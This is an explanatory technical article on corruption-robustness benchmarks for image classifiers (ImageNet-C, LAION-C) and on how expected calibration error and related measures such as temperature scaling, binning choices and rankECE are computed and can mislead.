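Most developers train image networks partly on altered copies of the training pictures, which is called data augmentation. They may crop, rotate or recolour a picture, and the network learns to give every copy the same label. The rules forbid training on the test corruptions, so careful researchers leave out any augmentation identical to one of them. For example, *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) avoids RandAugment, a common set of augmentations, because it conflicts with ImageNet-C.

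Leaving out augmentations that exactly match the test corruptions may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different kind of augmentation, and tested them on pictures with motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted or otherwise moved pictures still did much better than a network trained on clean pictures, while those trained on colour changes did not. Overlaid shifted copies look much like a blur.

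To measure this kind of similarity, the researchers ran pictures through a trained network before and after an alteration and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer, the internal values from which it computes its logits. Two alterations count as similar if they change these values in similar ways. The distance between a set of augmentations $A$ and a corruption $c$ is the distance from the corruption to the nearest augmentation in the set:

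$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar{f}(c) \rVert$$

Here $f(a)$ is the average change caused by augmentation $a$, and $\bar{f}(c)$ is the average change caused by the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 possible combinations of nine basic augmentations and compared the distance between the augmented and corrupted images with each network's error on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, not including brightness, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so networks trained on images more similar to the corrupted ones generally made fewer errors.

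A few training pictures with a similar corruption can be enough to keep the test error low. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained impulse noise. This is why the formula uses the nearest augmentation instead of the average one.

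The researchers then built a new test from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They created 30 candidates, selected the 10 most dissimilar to ImageNet-C's, and set their strengths so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same error on both tests. The next table shows the plain average errors of ResNet-50 networks.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
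|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix, which blends differently altered copies of a picture | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment combined with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are almost tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian's shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five other networks, which did not rely mainly on augmentation, had no consistent rise in error on the new corruptions, which is evidence that these were not simply harder.

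The researchers also applied the corruptions in memory instead of loading compressed files, which can change the exact errors, especially for corruptions that affect fine detail.

Mintun and colleagues point out that the four extra corruption types in ImageNet-C are too similar to the 15 standard ones to show whether a network can handle unfamiliar corruptions. They recommend choosing a network's settings with one group of corruptions and testing it on a dissimilar group.

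### LAION-C: a test with unfamiliar distortions

If a small share of similar pictures is also enough in web-scale training, even corruptions that are uncommon on the web could affect the results. Li and colleagues created LAION-C because web pictures already contain some of the test corruptions. It has six artificial distortions, each at five severity levels, that they expected to be very rare on the web.

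| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with another image of similar colour | 4 × 4 tiles | 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, slanted lines | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and other shapes | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
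| Stickers | Covers the picture with small pieces of other pictures | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares lighter and darker | Change of 50 | Change of 150 to 255 |

To make the test practical for people, the researchers reduced ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool". They selected 273 pictures per class and removed any that also showed an object from another class. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives about 131,000 test images. They set the hardest level so that either people or a standard network would do no better than guessing.

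One study tested 58 image networks, 19 students, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose AI models that newer versions have since replaced. The students sat in a darkened room, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes. They gave 11,400 answers in total.

| | Overall accuracy | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Geometric shapes | Stickers | Luminance checkerboard |
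|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
| EVA02-L | 66.8% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% |
| Best student | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
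| Average student | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% |

The best networks beat the best student overall, mostly because they did better on shapes, stickers and checkerboards, but the best student was still ahead on mosaics. The networks probably don't recognise objects the way people do. At the highest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that some networks guess the class from the little background still visible.

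The researchers also checked that the task was possible by training a large network further on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the distorted pictures still contain enough information for much better results. This training was only a check, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C.

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar input. First, they easily found LAION-400M pictures similar to those in ImageNet-C. Second, modern networks did well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C were lower and more spread out. Third, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of images differ in the features a trained network extracts. The distance from the LAION pictures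 was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C.

The argument from the scores is the weakest of these, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The FID is more direct evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but there is no fixed FID above which a collection counts as unfamiliar.

### Reasons to keep ImageNet-C

Ordinary cameras produce the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, but they do not turn a picture into a mosaic of other pictures. ImageNet-C is therefore the more relevant test for a buyer who needs a camera system to work in fog. That buyer has no reason to object if the network trained on foggy pictures. Training on the same kinds of damage is a problem only when researchers use the score as evidence that a network can handle damage it has never seen.

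ImageNet-C and LAION-C also put most pairs of networks in the same order. Across 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues measured a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66, which corresponds to agreement on about 83% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The strong results on LAION-C led Li and colleagues to conclude that the best networks had become better at handling unexpected input. Exposure to similar pictures is therefore unlikely to explain all of the progress on ImageNet-C.

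Nor does ImageNet-C fail to separate the best networks. *DINOv3* compares nine recent ones, with images 448 or 512 pixels wide.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 11.6 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 12.1 | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 14.1 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 12.1 | 33.0 |
| Franca | 15.2 | 40.0 |

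The models' clean errors are within 4.5 points of each other, but the highest mCE is twice the lowest. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP have the same clean error but differ by 3.5 points in mCE.

Training on web pictures does not guarantee a good score either. In *DINOv2*'s tests, OpenCLIP, which was trained on the web collection LAION-2B, had an mCE of 45.3. iBOT, which was trained on a larger version of ImageNet, did slightly better with 43.9. The two networks also differ in design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of web pictures. Still, OpenCLIP should have done better if seeing similar damage in training were enough for a low mCE.

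Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar pattern in 36 networks. They measured how often a distortion made a network mislabel a picture it had previously labelled correctly, and averaged the results over six groups of tests, including ImageNet-C. This rate was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower with a network ten times as large. The largest DINOv2 network had the lowest rate, 10.3%. The SigLIP networks came close, but they had trained on about 155 times as many pictures.

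Some widely used networks still perform poorly on ImageNet-C. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP, which was trained on web images and their captions. Its accuracy was 55.0% on images with changed brightness but 13.0% on those with Gaussian noise.

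## How expected calibration error is computed

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy on a set of test images. The calculation uses the network's confidence in the label it predicts for each image and whether that label is right. Unlike mCE, it doesn't use a baseline network. ECE ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers write it as a fraction or a percentage, so 0.068 and 6.8% are the same value.

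### Perfect calibration and the ideal measure

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of right labels equals the confidence:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the correct class and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the accuracy on images that the network labels with confidence $p$.

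No real classifier meets this standard exactly. The ideal measure of how far it falls short is the expected absolute gap between the two sides:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) - p\right|\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the confidences the network produces, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.6 in 40% of its labels and 0.9 in the rest. If it is right 50% of the time at 0.6 and 90% of the time at 0.9, the expected gap is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0, or 0.04.

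Real networks produce many confidence values, not just two. One label may have a confidence of 0.8137 and another 0.8142, and a finite test set rarely contains enough images with exactly the same confidence to measure accuracy at that value. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, formally, the formula conditions on an event with probability zero.

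Treating each image as its own group gives the wrong calibration error, because the accuracy of a single label is always 0 or 1. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 in every label and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.2 for each right label and 0.8 for each wrong one. The average gap would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, although the true calibration error is 0.

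### Grouping predictions into bins

ECE gets around this by grouping images with similar confidence. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width. With 10 bins, the first runs from 0 to 0.1 and the last from 0.9 to 1.
2. Put each image into the bin that contains the network's confidence in its label.
3. For each bin, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence.
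4. Take the difference between the two and ignore its sign.
5. Multiply each difference by the bin's share of all images, and add up the results.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Empty bins add nothing.

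There is a quicker way to do the same calculation by hand. Multiplying a bin's accuracy by its number of images gives the number of right labels, $R_m$. Multiplying its mean confidence by the same number gives the sum of its confidences, $C_m$, which is how many right labels there would be if the confidences were accurate. Therefore

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |R_m - C_m|$$

Pavlovic works through an example with nine images and five bins. The top bin has three images, with confidences of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92. These add up to 2.60, and two of the predictions are correct, so the difference is 0.60. In the next bin down, the confidences of four images add up to 2.75, and three predictions are correct, so the difference is 0.25. In the middle bin, the confidences of two images add up to 1.09, and one prediction is correct, so the difference is 0.09. The ECE is (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.09)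 ÷ 9, or about 0.104.

The binned result estimates the ideal measure and depends partly on the number of bins and the position of their edges. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used 10 bins, and Guo and colleagues used 15.

### Worked example: 1,000 images

Suppose a network labels 1,000 images, and all of its confidences fall into three of ten bins.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
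|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **0.856** | **0.788** | | **0.068** |

The ECE is 0.068. This equals the difference between the network's mean confidence over all 1,000 images (0.856) and its accuracy (0.788), because the network is overconfident in every bin. When all the gaps have the same sign, averaging them bin by bin gives the same size of gap as subtracting overall accuracy from overall mean confidence.

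Now suppose that the network labels 65 of the 100 images in the lowest bin correctly instead of 50. It is then underconfident in that bin, because its accuracy exceeds its average confidence by 0.10.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the lowest bin | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Mean confidence | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Overall gap | 0.068 | 0.053 |
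| ECE | 0.068 | 0.073 |

The overall gap falls to 0.053 because underconfidence in one bin partly cancels overconfidence in the others. ECE uses the absolute gap in each bin, so nothing cancels, and it rises to 0.073 even though the network makes 15 fewer mistakes than before.

The overall gap, which is the ECE with a single bin, can never be larger than the ECE with more bins on the same images. Comparing the two is useful because ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a signed ECE, which subtracts confidence from accuracy. It would be −0.068 in the first version of the example and −0.053 in the second. A negative value means the network is overconfident on average. If its absolute value is smaller than the ECE, as in the second version, the network is overconfident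 at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is a diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right. The network is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal, where accuracy is lower than confidence, and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it. Each point's vertical distance from the diagonal is that bin's gap.

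The first version of the example has points at (0.55, 0.50), (0.75, 0.66) and (0.96, 0.90), all below the diagonal. In the second version, the first point moves to (0.55, 0.65), above the diagonal, and the other two stay the same. The diagram therefore shows a mixture of underconfidence and overconfidence, which a single ECE value does not show.

Many papers draw bars instead of points. Lane recommends placing a point at each bin's mean confidence, because the centre of the bin can be misleading. The centre of the top bin is 0.95, for example, so a point drawn there would show a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.06.

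A reliability diagram doesn't show how many images each bin contains. The middle point in the example is farthest from the diagonal, but the top bin contributes more to the ECE because it holds twice as many images. Bin counts can be much more uneven for real networks. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, found that nearly 92% of a ResNet-50's predictions on CIFAR-10 fell into the top bin of ten. Guo and colleagues show how predictions are distributed by printing a histogram of confidences above each of their main diagrams.

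### Maximum calibration error

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

In the example, the maximum calibration error is 0.09 in the first version and 0.10 in the second. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

MCE takes no account of bin size. If a bin contains only one image, misclassified with a confidence of 0.45, its gap is 0.45, and that image may determine the MCE of the whole test. Guo and colleagues found that MCE seemed very sensitive to the choice of bins and was less suitable for small test sets. One of their networks, which read house numbers in street photographs, had an ECE of 0.44% and an MCE of 19.36%.

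The mean corruption error, mCE, is a different measure from MCE and doesn't use confidence. Sources also use the abbreviation MCE for different formulas. A University of Washington course note, *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, multiplies each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions before taking the largest, which would give 0.036 in the example instead of 0.09. Lane also lists a "marginal" error, abbreviated MCE, that averages over classes. It is therefore worth checking the formula before comparing published values.

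### Calibration of the top class, each class and the full set of probabilities

A classifier computes a probability for every class, but ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the other probabilities can matter. Two classifiers both assign a 90% probability to a picture containing no creature, but one assigns the remaining 10% to "person" and the other to "animal". ECE does not distinguish between these outputs, although a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently.

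There are three common definitions of calibration for classifiers with many classes:

- **Top class:** of the labels with a confidence of 0.6, 60% are right. ECE estimates departures from this.
- **Each class:** of the images to which the network gives a 0.6 probability of "cat", 60% show a cat. The same holds for every class and every probability, including classes that the network doesn't predict.
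- **Full set of probabilities:** of the images with probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for toad, 60% show a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a toad. The same holds for every other combination.

ECE uses only the probability of the top class, so it can be 0 even when the probabilities for individual classes are miscalibrated. Suppose a network sorts 100 pictures into cats and dogs. It labels 50 "cat" and 50 "dog", always with a confidence of 0.6. Only 10 of the "cat" labels are right, but all 50 "dog" labels are. Since 60 of the 100 labels are right, accuracy matches confidence and the ECE is 0. However, only 20% of the 50 pictures with a cat probability of 0.6 show a cat.

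Gupta and Ramdas give the example of a patient with a predicted 60% chance of a disease. The patient needs to know how reliable that figure is for that disease, and an average over different diseases is of little use. In their CIFAR-10 test, a ResNet-50's accuracy in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 was close to its mean confidence of 0.545, but the model was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another.

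Vaicenavicius and colleagues state that the three definitions are equivalent when there are only two classes. The cat-and-dog example is an exception, since it meets only the first definition. The last two are equivalent with two classes because each probability then determines the other.

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, propose a classwise ECE for the second definition. It repeats the binning for every class, using the probability of that class and how often the class actually occurs, and then averages over the $K$ classes:

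$$\text{classwise-ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \mathrm{prob}_k(B_{m,k})\right|$$

Here $B_{m,k}$ is the set of images whose probability for class $k$ falls into bin $m$, $\mathrm{freq}_k$ is the share of them that belong to class $k$, and $\mathrm{prob}_k$ is their mean probability for that class.

A network can pass the tests for the top class and for each class but fail the test for the full set. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a three-class example in which a classifier produces six sets of probabilities equally often.

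| Class 1: predicted (actual) | Class 2: predicted (actual) | Class 3: predicted (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (20%) | 30% (20%) | 60% (60%) |
| 10% (0%) | 60% (70%) | 30% (30%) |
| 30% (20%) | 10% (20%) | 60% (60%) |
| 30% (40%) | 60% (50%) | 10% (10%) |
| 60% (70%) | 10% (0%) | 30% (30%) |
| 60% (50%) | 30% (40%) | 10% (10%) |

The confidence is always 60%, and on average 60% of the predicted labels are right. For each class, the predicted probabilities also match the actual shares when averaged over rows with the same prediction. For example, class 1 has a predicted probability of 10% in the top two rows, and its actual shares there, 20% and 0%, average 10%. But the predicted probabilities don't match the actual shares for all three classes in any single row.

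The definition for the full set of probabilities is the strictest but the least practical. Bins would have to cover every combination of probabilities, and Lane notes that most would be empty or nearly so. According to Gupta and Ramdas, checking this kind of calibration becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes. Most research on image classifiers therefore reports calibration of the top class.

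### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence by dividing all its logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for toad, for example, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.66 to 0.50. As $T$ grows, the confidence approaches 1 divided by the number of classes.

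The procedure is short:

1. Train the network, then keep all its internal values fixed.
2. Run it on labelled images that were not in the training set, and record the logits.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest penalty on these images.
4. Divide the logits of every new image by that $T$ before applying softmax.

The penalty is the negative log-likelihood, which is usually also the loss used to train the network. For each image, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it is much larger for a mistake made with high confidence than for one made with low confidence.

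Suppose there are two classes and the winning logit is always 2 higher than the other. At temperature $T = 1$, the confidence is always 0.88, but only 75% of the predicted labels are right. The average penalty is 0.63 at $T = 1$, 0.56 at $T = 1.82$ and 0.60 at $T = 4$. The best temperature is 1.82, which lowers the confidence to 0.75, the same as the accuracy.

A computer can find the best temperature easily because the penalty has no misleading low points. *VOLTA* (2026) includes a short proof. If $\beta = 1/T$, the penalty for one image with correct class $y$ is

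$$-\beta z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_j}$$

The first term is a straight line in $\beta$ and the second curves upwards, so their sum has at most one minimum. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in 10 iterations, which took a fraction of a second. ECE would be harder to minimise directly, because it can jump when a small change in confidence moves an image into another bin.

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because it divides all the logits by the same positive number. If the logit for cat is higher than the logit for dog, it is still higher after the division, and softmax keeps that order. Clean error, every corruption error and mCE therefore stay the same.

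The images used to fit $T$ must be separate from the training images, on which the network is usually too accurate to reveal its overconfidence. They should also be separate from the test images, or the measured ECE will be too low. Guo and colleagues used their validation sets to fit $T$. Minderer and colleagues fitted it on a random 20% of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the other 80%. When they tested on ImageNet-C, they also left out the corrupted copies of the images used for fitting.

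Some programs provide only probabilities, not logits. The logarithms of the probabilities work just as well in principle, because they differ from the logits by the same amount for every class.

### What temperature scaling achieved in 2017

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for calibration in 2017. The next table shows some of their results, with 15 bins.

| Network | Test set | Test error, before and after (%) | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) |
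|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-100 | 26.45 | 10.37 | 1.18 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.83 |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 22.57 | 6.28 | 1.99 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 22.31 | 5.48 | 1.86 |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence with a single parameter, cut ResNet-110's expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 by more than 90%. The network's maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, fell from 35.5% to 4.74%. DenseNet-40's maximum calibration error on the same dataset fell only from 21.52% to 19.4%.

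More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling, which recombines all the logits, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, too many to fit reliably with 5,000 validation images. It raised ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49% and its test error to 38.77%. Histogram binning, which replaces the probabilities in each bin with the frequency observed there, lowered the ECE to 2.66% but raised the test error to 34.78%, because it can change the predicted class.

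Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor and offset. The fitted factors were almost equal, so they concluded that a single number could capture most of the miscalibration. Kull and colleagues found errors that remained after temperature scaling, which uses a single number. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject top-class calibration but clearly rejected calibration of each class. They also found that matrix scaling often beat temperature scaling when they added a penalty to keep its many numbers small.

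A single temperature also can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same network. In the second version of the 1,000-image example, a temperature above 1 would reduce the overconfidence in the upper two bins but worsen the underconfidence among the other 100 images.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) write in *CalArena* that temperature scaling is arguably still the most widely used method for classifiers with many classes. They compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, most on tabular data and 41 on images. Methods that adjust probabilities smoothly did better than those that sort them into bins, and problems with very many classes needed methods designed for them. Temperature scaling meets both conditions, but so do newer methods with more adjustable parameters. The team ranked methods mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference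 between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, because a method can lower ECE while making predictions less useful.

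## Why an ECE value can mislead

A published ECE is an estimate from a limited number of test images. The estimate is too low when overconfident and underconfident predictions fall into the same bin and cancel out. Bins with very few images can make it too high, because accuracy then differs from confidence by chance. Even an exact ECE would not show whether a network is more confident in its right labels than in its wrong ones.

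### Cancellation inside a bin

Suppose a network labels 1,000 images. Its confidence is 0.91 on half of them, and 99% of those labels are right. Its confidence is 0.99 on the other half, and 91% of those labels are right. The network is underconfident by 0.08 on the first half and overconfident by 0.08 on the second, so its true calibration error is 0.08.

With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 predictions fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. The mean confidence and the accuracy in that bin are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. With 15 bins, an edge at about 0.933 splits the predictions into two halves, and the ECE is 0.08.

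*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any fixed set of bins, the binned error can be 0 when the true error is at least 0.49.

The network in the example is less accurate where it is more confident, which would be unusual, but cancellation doesn't require this. If 93% of the labels at 0.91 and 97% of those at 0.99 were right, the bin's gap would still be 0, although the true error would be 0.02.

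Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden error in a VGG16 network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 validation images to correct the network's confidence with Platt scaling (which fits an S-shaped curve), another 5,000 to choose the bins and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose as they added more, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. These figures are for a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, but the researchers report the same pattern for ordinary ECE. The rise alone doesn't prove that errors were cancelling within the larger bins, because smaller bins also contain more sampling noise.

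### Sampling noise

Suppose a perfectly calibrated network makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. On average 80 will be right, but one test might give 77 and another 84. ECE uses the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence, so a shortfall and a surplus both count as error. The expected ECE is about 0.03, although the true calibration error is 0.

For $m$ predictions with confidence $p$ in one bin, the expected gap of a perfectly calibrated network is approximately

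$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{\pi m}}$$

Halving this noise takes four times as many images. The noise is also smaller when confidence is close to 1. For 100 predictions at 0.99, the expected gap is about 0.007.

With more bins, each bin holds fewer predictions, so its measured accuracy is noisier. The next table is for 1,000 predictions with confidences very close to 0.8, divided equally among the bins. The true calibration error is 0 in every row.

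| Number of bins | Predictions per bin | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.320 |

Adding bins therefore reduces cancellation but increases noise. Only a larger test set allows more bins without more noise.

Noise distorts ECE most when a network is well calibrated. If the true gap in a bin is 0.20, random variation of 0.04 raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average stays close to 0.20. If the true gap is 0, any variation raises the measured gap. On a small test set, an ECE of 1% or 2% after temperature scaling could therefore be mostly noise.

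Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the combined effect of both problems. The true calibration error of a real network is unknown, so they fitted two curves to the outputs of each of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. One curve described how often each confidence occurred, and the other described the accuracy at each confidence. From these curves, they could calculate the true error and generate artificial test sets of any size.

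They used the variant with squared gaps, as Kumar and colleagues did. In a related simulation of perfectly calibrated networks, the measured error could be about 2% even with 5,000 images. With 200 images, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Reliably detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500 images, only true errors above 10% could be reliably detected.

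A simulation can estimate how much noise adds to the ECE on a particular test. It keeps the network's confidences but replaces each real outcome with a random one that is correct with probability equal to the confidence. The confidences are perfectly calibrated for these simulated outcomes, so the average ECE over many repetitions comes only from noise. If the real ECE is no higher than this average, the test does not show that the network is miscalibrated.

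### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The bins usually have equal widths, but equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions. For example, with 1,000 predictions and ten equal-mass bins, the first bin contains the 100 predictions with the lowest confidence and the last contains the 100 with the highest.

Modern networks tend to make many predictions with confidence close to 1. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that one or two equal-width bins usually contribute most of the ECE. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out within the crowded bins, and the nearly empty bins give noisy estimates. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrower where predictions are concentrated. In the example with confidences of 0.91 and 0.99, two equal-mass bins would separate the halves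 and give the correct value of 0.08.

Nixon and colleagues found that changing the number of bins often changed how methods of correcting confidence ranked against each other. They applied several methods to a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ranked them using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average rank correlation between these rankings was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

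In another test, Nixon and colleagues ranked eight correction methods with 32 versions of calibration error. The versions differed in bin type, in whether they squared the gaps, and in whether they used only the top class or all classes. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one version. Temperature scaling came first under standard ECE but third under a version with equal-mass bins and a separate calculation for each class. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because calibration of the top class and calibration of every class are different properties.

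Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates of ECE than equal-width bins. They also proposed ECE-sweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. A fall suggests that the bins have become small enough for noise to matter.

The choice of estimator can also change which correction method appears best. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods: temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Standard ECE ranked the same method first as their best estimate of the true error for only three networks, while ECE-sweep did so for seven. However, ECE-sweep may have had an advantage, because both it and the fitted curves behind that estimate assume that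 accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

Another option is to subtract the expected noise. If a bin contains $m$ predictions and its true accuracy is $a$, noise adds $a(1-a)/m$ to the squared gap on average, which is easy to estimate from the bin's measured accuracy. In the simulations, the corrected estimator with equal-mass bins did better than ECE-sweep on perfectly calibrated networks, but worse on networks with realistic errors. The correction doesn't prevent cancellation, because the estimator still averages the gaps within each bin.

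### Estimating calibration error without bins

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose an estimator called rankECE, which compares neighbouring predictions instead of sorting them into bins. It applies to any event with two outcomes, such as whether a label is right or wrong. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence.
2. For each prediction, subtract the confidence from the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The result is the residual.
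3. Multiply each residual by the next one in the list.
4. Add up the products and divide by the number of predictions.

As a formula, with confidences $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_n$ and outcomes $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-c_i)(y_{i+1}-c_{i+1})$$

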